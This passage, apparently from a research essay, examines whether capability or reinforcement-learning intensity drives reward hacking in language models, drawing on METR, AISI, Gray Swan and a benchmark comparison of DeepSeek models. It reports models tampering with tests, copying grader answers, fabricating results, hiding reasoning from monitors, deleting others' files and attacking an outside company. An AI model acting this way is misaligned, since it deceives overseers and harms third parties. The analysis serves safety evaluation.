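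If the loophole is known, researchers can instead check each success against a stronger reference. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) counts a response as a hack if it earns the proxy reward but fails once the researchers remove the loophole. If the prompt contains a leaked answer, they replace it with a wrong one and see whether the model fails. This test identifies individual hacks and ignores ordinary wrong answers, unlike a gap between average scores. If the grader is a learned reward model, a larger reward model can be the reference, though it may share some of the smaller one's flaws.

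For unplanned exploits, researchers usually rely on people or judge models to read the transcripts. A judge's accuracy can depend on the tasks: Zhong and colleagues' judges caught 86–89% of cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. Suppose a weak model has a true exploit rate of 10% and the judge catches 87% of its exploits, while a stronger model working on more complex tasks has a true rate of 14% and the judge catches 50%. The measured exploit rate would be 8.7% for the weak model and 7% for the stronger one. People therefore need to check a sample of the transcripts that the judge passed as honest, separately for weak and strong models.

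Researchers must also decide whether to count all exploits or only those that earn a reward. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines answers to hard science and mathematics problems that relied on guessing or numerical search where the problem called for a derivation. Judges flagged such shortcuts in 60.4% of GPT-4.1's solutions and 22.0% of GPT-5.5's. But GPT-4.1's shortcuts seldom led to the right answer, so GPT-5.5 had the higher rate of shortcuts that earned credit, at 10.1% of solutions compared with 4.4%. Counting only the shortcuts that earned credit is more relevant to training, because RL reinforces an exploit only if it scores. Counting all of them comes closer to measuring disposition, although an educated guess on a problem that a model can't solve is at most a mild form of cheating.

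### Capability

RL cannot change a model's parameter count, so parameter count is a convenient measure of initial capability within a family of models pretrained on the same data. It works less well across families. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) applied the same RL recipe to Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model reached about 59% on held-out mathematics problems, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached about 50%.

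Pretraining loss reflects the amount and quality of training data as well as model size. To compare models by loss, an evaluator needs to test them on the same text, adjust for differences in how they split text into tokens, and use checkpoints from before RL, which commercial developers rarely release. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same loss may differ in the skills needed to tamper with a test script.

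Benchmark scores are much easier to obtain, but for a released model they measure final capability. The MMLU trend in *SpecBench* therefore compares models by final capability. Hacking can also inflate benchmark scores. Of the 11 models Ren and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 48.1%, and Kimi K3 was second at 46.9%. When the researchers credited only answers reached without a shortcut, Kimi K3 led with 41.7% and GPT-5.5 fell to third with 38.0%. If cheating raises capability scores, capability and cheating will appear correlated even if neither affects the other.

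The most relevant measure of capability is usually the honest success rate on the tasks where researchers look for hacking. It corresponds to *q* in the growth formula and shows how much the model has to gain from an exploit. Roth and colleagues estimate it by the hack-free win rate, the share of games won among those in which the model did not hack. This estimate can be too high if models hack mainly when a game is hard. Suppose a model can honestly win 90% of 50 easy games and 10% of 50 hard ones, for an overall rate of 50%. If it hacks 40 of the hard games, 60 hack-free games remain, and it wins about 46 of them, or 77%. A safer method is to run the model on a copy of the tasks with the exploit removed. Doing this with the checkpoint from which RL will start measures initial capability.

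A model's honest success is weak evidence of whether it can find and carry out an exploit. An experiment that tests the capability explanation should measure that skill separately, for example by telling the model to look for exploits and recording how many it can use.

### The amount of RL

The number of training steps is the simplest measure but the least informative across different set-ups. If one run samples 256 attempts per step and another samples 1,024, the second makes four times as many attempts in the same number of steps. Exploit discovery depends on the number of attempts, which is the *N* in the discovery formula. The number of distinct training problems is a poor substitute, because Tan and colleagues found that repeating a small set of problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using new ones for the same total volume of training.

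As in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, identical steps do not guarantee equal learning. Tan and colleagues ran RL on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and fitted the results with

log *L* = −*k*(*N*) log *X* + *E*(*N*),

where *L* is the share of test problems the model fails, *X* is the amount of training data or compute, *N* is here the number of parameters, and *E*(*N*) sets the starting level for each size. The learning efficiency *k*(*N*) increased with model size, though the gains shrank beyond 32 billion parameters. With *k* = 0.1, ten times as much training reduces failures by 21%. With *k* = 0.2, it reduces them by 37%. Equal steps therefore give a larger model more optimization in the sense of more change per step. If a larger model also learns exploits faster, an experiment with equal steps will count the faster learning as part of the effect of capability.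 Such an experiment does not show whether the larger model would hack more after learning the same amount.

Equal compute favours the smaller model because it gets more attempts. Early in training, Tan and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one at equal compute for this reason. Matching runs by compute instead of by number of attempts can reverse a result about hacking. Suppose a small model starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance of using an exploit on each attempt, and a model ten times larger starts with a 3 in 100,000 chance. If both make 100,000 attempts, the exploit has a 63% chance of appearing in the small model's run and a 95% chance in the large model's. If each attempt by the large model uses ten times as much compute and the two runs have equal compute, the large model makes only 10,000 attempts, and its chance falls to 26%.

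A different approach is to measure how far RL has moved the model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and its starting point. For a prompt *x*, *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) gives it as

KL = Σ *π*(*y*|*x*) log [*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)],

where *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the trained model produces output *y*, *π*₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability for the starting model, and the sum runs over all possible outputs. The KL divergence is zero if training has changed nothing, and it is large when the trained model often produces outputs that the starting model rarely did. If RL raises the probability of an exploit from 1% to 50% and changes nothing else, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6.

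KL divergence can be used to compare runs with different batch sizes and step sizes, but it is not comparable between optimization methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared RL with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest score. RL needed far more divergence both to improve the true score and to over-optimize the proxy. Without a KL penalty, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of RL steps. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter its behaviour.

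Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that fine-tuning on example answers can move a model much further than RL does to reach the same skill at a new task. If a model had both, its divergence from the pretrained model may largely reflect the fine-tuning. An evaluator who wants to measure RL should therefore measure divergence from the checkpoint at which RL began, using prompts from the RL tasks.

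A more serious problem with using KL divergence to equalize the amount of RL is that experimenters can't set it directly, as they can the number of attempts. Divergence results from training, and learning to hack increases it. In the example above, the entire divergence of 1.6 came from the exploit. Comparing models at equal divergence can therefore hide the difference in hacking that the experiment is meant to find, and it can introduce the same collider bias as matching on final capability. The proxy score, which Gao and colleagues suggest as another measure of optimization, has the same problem. Experimenters do better to fix the number of attempts and updates in advance, then report compute, divergence and proxy score alongside the exploit rate.

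### Opportunity

A model that can do a task honestly has less reason to cheat, so the hack rate depends on how hard the tasks are for that model. Roth and colleagues tested this with five models and three games, each at five levels of difficulty. They made the games harder by cutting Wordle guesses from six to two, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi, and shuffling a sliding-tile puzzle more thoroughly. The hack rate rose with difficulty for most models and games. In one two-guess Wordle game, a model read the source code, found that the game completed short guesses with letters from the secret word, and decided to use the bug. Each combination of model, game and level had only ten runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single rate.

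Other studies also found more reward hacking on harder tasks. Ren and colleagues reported a shortcut rate of 2.2% on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that models that used almost no exploits on standard tasks used more on harder variants.

Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with models cheating more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier. This is probably because difficulty has two effects. It makes honest success less likely, which gives a model more reason to cheat, but it can also make cheating harder, since a model may need to understand a large code base before it can fool the tests. On impossible tasks the first effect disappears, because honest success is impossible however hard the original task was. In the games, the planted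 exploits stayed in place as the puzzles got harder, so the first effect could outweigh the second.

Two models with the same disposition to cheat can have very different exploit rates if one has more opportunity. Suppose a model cheats on a fraction *d* of the tasks it cannot solve and never cheats on the others. If its honest success rate is *q*, its exploit rate is *d*(1 − *q*). With *d* at 20%, a model that can solve 50% of the tasks has an exploit rate of 10%, and one that can solve 90% has an exploit rate of 2%. Doubling *d* to 40% for the stronger model would raise its exploit rate to only 4%, so an evaluator who saw only the overall rates would conclude that it was the safer model even though it was more inclined to cheat.

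Dividing the exploit rate by the share of tasks that a model can't solve recovers *d* in this example. With real models, the calculation requires estimating the honest success rate on an exploit-free copy of the tasks, and it fails if models also cheat on tasks they could have solved. Disposition may also differ between models. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models took shortcuts more often, even among only the problems that each model had failed to solve properly. The correlation between accuracy and this shortcut rate was −0.86.

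An agent that makes little effort can also hack less often because it has fewer opportunities. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, Kimi K2.5 hacked in 20.8% of all runs, by far the lowest rate of the seven agents, but it recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. In the runs where it did record experiments, its hacking rate was 46.8%, close to GPT-5.4's 50.0%.

For these reasons, a study should report exploit rates at matched difficulty as well as overall. To match difficulty, an evaluator gives each model tasks that it solves honestly at about the same rate, say 50%. In the example above, both models would then have an exploit rate of 10%. The overall rate is useful if both models will do the same work, but less useful for predicting what happens when people give a better model harder work. Gabor and colleagues warn that a falling rate on a fixed benchmark may mean only that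 hacking has moved to harder tasks.

The main objection to matching models on task difficulty is that each model is then tested on different tasks. Tasks that a strong model solves half the time may involve large code bases and long sessions, while those for a weak model may fit on a page. The harder tasks may offer more exploits, and judges may miss more of them. A difference in exploit rates could then come from the tasks instead of the models. Games like those of Roth and colleagues reduce this problem, because the evaluator can add disks to the Tower of Hanoi for the stronger model and leave the planted solution file in the same place. If difficulty can't be adjusted this way, the evaluator can run both models on the full range of tasks and plot each model's exploit rate against its honest success rate. Readers can then compare the models both at equal difficulty and on the same tasks.

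## Reading trends across released models

The easiest way to study the causes of reward hacking is to collect the exploit rates that evaluators have already published for successive models. This takes no training runs, and it covers the commercial models that people use. By December 2026, several series of these rates existed. Some show hacking increasing and others don't, and even a clear trend can't separate the effects of capability from those of RL intensity.

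### The published series

METR began reporting the problem in mid-2025 with *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which describes increasingly clear cases over the preceding months in models from several developers. The models exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the task's set-up, although they disavowed such strategies when asked. Telling a model not to cheat made little difference. Rogero's September 2026 review of the evidence for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reproduces METR's figures from one experiment. The hacking rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with a request not to cheat, 70% with a request not to reward hack, and 95% with a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

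In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR did not publish the rate itself. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

The cheating also made Sol's capability hard to measure. METR estimates capability using a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR considered none of the three estimates robust.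 On a graph of exploit rate against time horizon, Sol's time horizon could therefore vary by a factor of more than 20 depending on how the researcher scores cheating, the same behaviour that the exploit rate measures.

Not all of METR's next published evaluations extend the series. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks to judge its effect on AI research, but did not try to assess its alignment.

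The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it tested for cheating attempted to cheat. The Decoder reports the rates for five models on simulated hacking tasks with explicit rules. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If AISI ran each model about 475 times, two models with the same true rate could differ by 4 percentage points by chance. The three OpenAI models therefore show no trend. GPT-5.6 Sol, the worst public model in METR's tests, ranked between the other two OpenAI models in AISI's.

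The lowest rates come from the company Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker of safety tests on December 1, 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models for reward hacking and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further figures from the same test:

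| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The estimates are imprecise. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly reaching the rates of GPT-6.2 Sol at the low end and Gemini 4 Neon at the high end. The fall from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 looks too large to be chance, though the estimate for Opus 5 is also uncertain.

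METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Sol on different tasks, and they counted different things, so their results together do not show that OpenAI nearly eliminated cheating in five months. METR counted exploits of bugs in the evaluation and strategies that the task disallowed. Gray Swan also counted crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one of its scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

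Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend over time in EvilGenie, a coding environment where agents can hardcode answers or edit the test files. Rogero's review concludes that results are mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. He reports that Cursor found they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models, and that *ImpossibleBench* found the same, except for Anthropic's Claude models. He also reports that *SpecBench* found the reverse. The exceptions suggest that something besides capability affects hacking and varies by developer. Because the two exceptions involve different developers, the choice of test probably matters too.

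### Why neither a rise nor a fall isolates capability

The change in exploit rate between two releases is the sum of the effects of capability, RL and everything else the developer altered, plus any interactions. Evaluators observe only the total. From Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, the rate fell by 10 percentage points. Greater capability might have added 4 points and more RL 6, while better graders and safety training removed 20. Or greater capability might have removed all 10 points while the other changes cancelled each other out. The published rates fit both explanations equally well. A 10-point rise would be just as ambiguous, since RL could have added 15 points while capability removed 5.

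Outsiders could rule out some of these explanations if they knew how much RL each model had received, but developers mostly keep this private. Cursor's statement that one model had 20 times as much RL as its predecessor is unusually informative, but it still leaves out how often the graders were wrong.

Developers also repair their graders. Rogero describes how Alibaba's Qwen team blocked GitHub actions that its coding agents had used to cheat, and the agents then tried other commands to get around the block. Such repairs, to training environments or tests, can lower a model's measured exploit rate even when it is more capable and has had more RL than its predecessor.

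Exploit rates may also fall because developers train directly against hacking, for example by penalizing attempts that a monitor flags. Researchers have tried inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, so that a hack no longer teaches it to disobey instructions. If developers adopt such methods at about the time their models become more capable, a fall in exploit rates may not be due to capability.

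Models may also recognize that they are being tested, which could raise or lower the exploit rate. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment and had substantial awareness of its situation. A model that recognizes a test for cheating may behave better than usual. But Rogero reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and then searched for the answers. Anthropic documented 2 successful attempts and 16 failed ones. A more capable model might have succeeded in all 18, which would have raised the count of successful hacks ninefold even though the model tried no more often.

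Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect reward hacking more than the difference between two generations of model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra played chess against a strong program after being told that the game would test its ability. In all 20 runs, Astra used a chess engine available on the computer and didn't disclose this in its final answer. Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" that required the model to rely on its own reasoning. Astra stopped using the engine and lost all five games. Five runs can't rule out a rate of engine use as high as 45%, but the difference from 20 out of 20 is clear. Hoang argues that the original instruction had more than one reasonable interpretation, particularly for a model trained to use tools. If so, some of what evaluators count as cheating is a disagreement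 about what the task permits, and developers could reduce it by training models to interpret such instructions more strictly.

The other agents in a test can also change the rate of reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% cheated when they could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the others. Both groups used the same models, so neither capability nor RL can explain the difference. A published series that moves from single agents to teams could therefore show a steep rise unrelated to how developers trained the models.

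### Changes in detection

A published exploit rate includes only the exploits that evaluators detect, and detection has changed along with the models. In October 2025, METR (2025) said it had only recently begun using language models to monitor its test runs and had lacked reliable examples for checking those monitors, so it released a set of transcripts that people had reviewed by hand. In February 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had improved its automated monitors for cheating. Better monitors raise the measured rate even if models' behavior doesn't change. If models always cheat in 10% of runs and the share of cheating that monitors catch rises from 50% to 80%, the measured rate rises from 5% to 8%. To compare GPT-5.6 Sol with the models of 2025, a researcher should first run the current monitors on the old transcripts.

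Models can also become harder to catch. Rogero reports that when developers use monitors of a model's written reasoning as part of the training signal, the model can learn to obscure its reasoning while continuing to hack.

Suppose an evaluator's monitor catches only the exploits that a model mentions in its reasoning, and the true exploit rate stays at 10%. If reinforcement learning raises the share of exploits that go unmentioned from 10% to 40%, the measured rate will fall from 9% to 6%, and the evaluator will wrongly report that hacking has fallen by a third.

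AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it in writing and did not reliably admit it when asked, so reading a model's reasoning misses some cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that penalizing the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor cannot detect. A monitor that works early in training may miss most hacks by the end. This is a particular problem for reading trends across models, because the developers who work hardest to train hacking away could also produce the models whose remaining hacks are hardest to find.

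METR drew a similar conclusion from GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it, which suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR wrote that it could become more concerned if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. This warning is reasonable, but it makes trends even harder to interpret, since a fall in observed misbehaviour could mean either that models misbehave less or that they hide it better. The reassurance is also limited, because monitors that caught many overt hacks may still have missed an unknown number of covert ones.

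Planting exploits in the tasks and logging their use avoids much of this uncertainty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) did this for Terminal Bench, a widely used set of command-line and coding tasks, and compared frontier models under prompts that disclosed different amounts about the exploit. Repeating such a test on each new release would keep detection of the planted exploits constant, though models might learn to recognize them.

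### The statistics of two causes that rise together

Suppose that developers published the amount of RL behind every model, and that evaluators ran the same tests with perfect detection. A researcher could then try to separate the causes with a regression,

exploit rate = *a* + *bC* + *dR* + error,

where *C* is a model's initial capability and *R* its amount of RL. If both are measured in standard deviations across the models studied, *b* is the change in the exploit rate, in percentage points, when capability rises by one standard deviation and RL stays the same. The coefficient *d* is the corresponding effect of RL. The error term covers everything else, such as differences in safety training.

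The difficulty is that *C* and *R* rise together, which statisticians call collinearity. The variance of the estimate of *b* is

*σ*² / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *ρ*²)),

where *n* is the number of models, *σ* is the standard deviation of the errors, and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between capability and RL. The same formula applies to *d*. Collinearity therefore multiplies the variance by 1/(1 − *ρ*²), the variance inflation factor. With a correlation of 0.95, the factor is 1/(1 − 0.9025), or about 10.3, and the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is about 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation.

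Only models whose capability is out of proportion to their RL help to separate the two causes. If capability always rose in proportion to RL, no comparison between models could hold one fixed while the other varied. At a correlation of 0.95, less than a tenth of the variation in capability is independent of RL, and the estimate of *b* depends entirely on that part.

Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is modest when Gray Swan's rates run from 0.8% to 62.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of capability then has these margins:

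| Number of models | No correlation | Correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±7.9 points | ±25.2 points |
| 20 | ±4.8 points | ±15.5 points |

If the true effect of capability were an increase of 5 points, a typical study of 20 models would report an interval from about −10 to +20, which is too wide to show whether capability increases or reduces hacking. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 165 models, compared with about 17 if capability and reinforcement learning intensity were uncorrelated.

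The same data can measure the combined effect quite well. With 20 models, the standard error is 2.3 points for *b* + *d*, the effect of raising capability and RL together by one standard deviation each, but 14.5 points for *b* − *d*, the difference between the two effects. When the regression overestimates one effect, it nearly always underestimates the other by a similar amount. A trend across released models can therefore show fairly precisely what happens when developers increase both, but almost nothing about how much each contributes.

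In practice the problem is worse, because the formula assumes that each model's error is independent of the others, and twenty models from four developers do not meet this assumption. Models from the same developer share graders, training data and safety methods, so an unusually low rate in one will often recur in the next. Comparing models only within each developer would remove lasting differences between companies. But this leaves fewer comparisons, and capability and RL may rise together even more closely across one company's successive models than across the industry.

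Uncertain figures for RL cause a different problem, which more models would not solve. Suppose that RL causes all of the hacking, capability has no effect, and the correlation between RL and capability is again 0.95. If the researcher leaves RL out of the regression because nobody has published it, the regression will attribute 95% of RL's effect to capability. If the researcher uses estimates of RL, and random error makes up a fifth of their variance, the regression will attribute 68% of the effect to capability and 28% to RL. This happens because capability correlates more closely with the true amount of RL than the noisy estimates do. Benchmark scores are public and RL figures mostly are not, so this bias will tend to favour the capability explanation. Hacking that inflates benchmark scores would add to the bias.

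Models that break the pattern help separate the two causes more than additional models that follow it. If adding a few strongly pretrained models with little RL, or small models with a lot, lowered the correlation between capability and RL intensity to 0.8, the variance inflation factor would fall from 10.3 to 2.8. Such models are rare among commercial releases and tend to be unusual in other ways, so the researcher would have to check whether those other differences explain their exploit rates.

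### What a trend can establish

Trends can still refute the strong claim that capability forces exploit rates up whatever else developers do. They would refute it if exploit rates kept falling as models became more capable, and not just because fewer exploits were detected. The low rates of the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are promising evidence, but the tracker launched in December 2026 and cannot yet show that the fall will last. Gabor and colleagues' warning also applies, since hacking may have moved to harder tasks, where models have more reason to cheat.

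Such a fall could happen even if capability raises exploit rates, because better graders and safety training could more than offset the increase. A developer that took the fall to mean that capability is harmless, and stopped improving its graders, could see exploit rates rise again with the next model.

A rise in reward hacking across released models shows only that the developer's precautions were not enough on those tasks, as METR's results show for OpenAI in mid-2026. The cause could be greater capability or the additional RL.

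Forecasting may not require separating the two causes. If a developer's next model will have more capability and more RL in the usual proportions, the forecast needs only their combined effect, which can be estimated from past releases. But a developer most needs a forecast when it changes its methods, and a forecast based on past releases fails in that case.

Exploit rates are also a poor measure of severity. Rogero finds that hacks have become more sophisticated as models have become more capable, even though the evidence on frequency is mixed. When developers block one way to cheat, agents often look for another. In July 2026, this escalated to OpenAI agents attacking the model-sharing company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages. An exploit rate would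 count each of those runs the same as one in which an agent edited a test file.

### What developers could disclose

Developers could make trends more informative by publishing how much RL each model had. Total RL compute would help, but the number of attempts at each kind of task would be more useful, along with a note of which graders had changed since the last model. These figures would reduce the bias from guessing at the amount of RL, but they would not remove the collinearity, because capability and RL would still rise together across models.

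Intermediate checkpoints would help separate the effects of initial capability and RL, because all checkpoints from one RL run have the same initial capability but different amounts of RL. If four developers each released checkpoints at the same four amounts of RL, initial capability and amount of RL would be uncorrelated across the resulting 16 models. They would provide less evidence than 16 independent models, since each developer's checkpoints share everything else about their training, but outsiders could see whether exploit rates rose during each run. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. Checkpoints from before and during RL would have been more useful for separating the two effects.

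Developers could also publish exploit rates from training. The most useful figure is the share of rewarded attempts that were hacks, since RL reinforces those hacks. If this share stayed close to zero throughout a run and the finished model still hacks, the cause is probably pretraining, traits that RL teaches even with sound graders, or hacks that the monitors missed. To judge the last possibility, outsiders would need to know how many of the hacks in a hand-checked sample the monitors caught. They would also need to know whether the developer penalized flagged attempts, because a penalty makes a low rate weaker evidence of honest behaviour. METR argues that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether a model has merely become better at evading monitors, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

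## Comparing models that share pretraining but not post-training

A trend across released models mixes differences in pretraining with differences in RL. Comparing siblings, which are models post-trained in different ways from the same pretrained model, removes the differences in pretraining. Siblings share an architecture and an initial capability (*c* in the earlier notation), so pretraining alone can't explain a gap between their exploit rates. The gap estimates the total effect of RL, *E*(*c*, *r*₁) − *E*(*c*, *r*₀), only if the two post-training recipes differ in nothing except the amount of RL.

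Thaman applied this design to DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the same 671-billion-parameter base model. R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of runs and V3 in 0.6%, but their post-training differed in much more than the amount of RL.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

The benchmark gives an agent a command line, a Python interpreter and a folder of files, with no network access and a limit of 15 minutes per task. Its four task families have six steps each. In one family, the agent cleans raw event logs, extracts features, trains a predictive model and evaluates it. In the others, it traces a fault through service logs, speeds up a program without breaking it, or rebuilds a data set from fragments. Agents attempt some steps separately and others in chains, where later steps depend on the output of earlier ones.

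Every task can be solved honestly, but shortcuts are easy to find. In one log task, o3 listed the contents of a directory, found a metadata file meant for the grader, and copied the answers from it. This took two tool calls instead of about eight. In a data task, R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions and saw that it never loaded the trained model. R1-Zero then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty model file.

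Software logs every command and every file that the agent reads or writes, and fixed rules sort suspicious events into six categories, such as tampering with the grader or skipping required steps. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found 3 false alarms. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but with a sample that small, exploits could still have been missed in up to about 6% of unflagged runs, which is ten times V3's measured exploit rate.

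These are the results for all 13 models:

| Model | Task success | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
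| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of exploit episodes included an explicit rationale, which usually presented the exploit as an efficient way to finish the task. The reasoning traces in the paper's appendix are reconstructions of recurring patterns, not transcripts, so they are weak evidence of what any particular model was doing.

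### Harder tasks and stricter environments

The hard variants have 2 to 10 times as much data, more decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, but offer the same exploits. Honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls, up from 12 on the standard tasks. All 13 models used exploits more often, including the two Claude 4.5 models that had never done so on the standard tasks. Thaman concludes that the post-training of such models suppresses hacking only while an honest solution remains manageable.

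Part of the rise could reflect more opportunity, since models fail hard tasks more often, but V3's figures suggest that this is not the whole explanation. V3 failed 22.2% of standard tasks, so if it cheated only on tasks it couldn't solve, it cheated on 2.7% of those. At that rate, failing every hard task would give an exploit rate of 2.7%, below the 3.9% measured on hard tasks. However, V3's standard rate is based on about two exploits, and a true rate near the top of its confidence interval would remove the discrepancy.

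Exploit rates also rose with chain length and jumped at five steps. The fifth step in each family is the first that the grader checks against data the agent can't see, so from that step on the agent can't verify its work before submitting it.

Thaman also tested four measures to make the environment harder to exploit, separately and together. Averaged over all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 3.8% when the grader ran behind protected boundaries and parsed outputs strictly. It fell to 4.1% when the agent could see fewer files, to 4.4% with checks on each step, and to 5.2% with randomized intermediate outputs. All four together reduced it to 0.8%, somewhat lower than the 1.3% predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

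The 6.5% starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average of the standard rates in the table. Including some hard tasks would account for the difference, but the paper doesn't say that it included any. Either way, the models didn't change, so the fall from 6.5% shows how strongly an exploit rate depends on opportunity. We still don't know whether equally strict graders during training would have produced models less inclined to cheat.

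### The DeepSeek pair

The 95% confidence interval for the exploit rate is 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families, with rates of 12.1% to 15.8% against 0.4% to 0.8% for V3. On hard tasks, the gap widened from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points, but the ratio of R1-Zero's rate to V3's fell from 23 to 6. Task difficulty and post-training therefore interact positively on the additive scale and negatively on the multiplicative scale.

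The results by family need some caution. The stated sample sizes and intervals fit about 275 scored runs per model, with 2 exploits by V3 and 38 by R1-Zero. Each family would then have about 69 runs, so a single exploit would give a rate of 1.4%. V3's rate is above zero but below 1.4% in every family, so these rates can't be simple shares of those runs, and two exploits can't have occurred in four families. The overall gap is much too large to be chance, but the agreement between families adds little further evidence. All four comparisons also involve the same two models, so every difference in how DeepSeek trained them is present in all four.

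Thaman calls the comparison observational because the whole post-training pipeline differs. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's report on R1-Zero and its successor R1, describes V3 as the product of both supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL, although the benchmark labels V3 "SFT-focused", which could suggest that it had no RL.

However, V3 had much less RL than R1-Zero. Its entire post-training took about 5,000 GPU hours, while R1-Zero's RL took 101,000. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts in total.

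V3 also learned from RL indirectly, because DeepSeek used an internal R1 model to write the reasoning examples in V3's fine-tuning data. The pair therefore compares heavy direct RL with a small amount of RL plus imitation of a heavily trained model. If those examples passed on a tendency to hack, they raised V3's hacking rate, and the comparison understates the effect of RL. *Countdown-Code* shows that this kind of influence can be hard to detect before further training. Qwen3-8B hacked in only 3% of cases after fine-tuning on data that included some cheating, then in 17% after RL.

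The benchmark paper does not specify which version of V3 it tested. DeepSeek (2025) released an update in March 2025 with better reasoning and "smarter tool-use capabilities". If the paper tested the update, the figures for the original V3's post-training may not apply.

### Added RL or missing restraint

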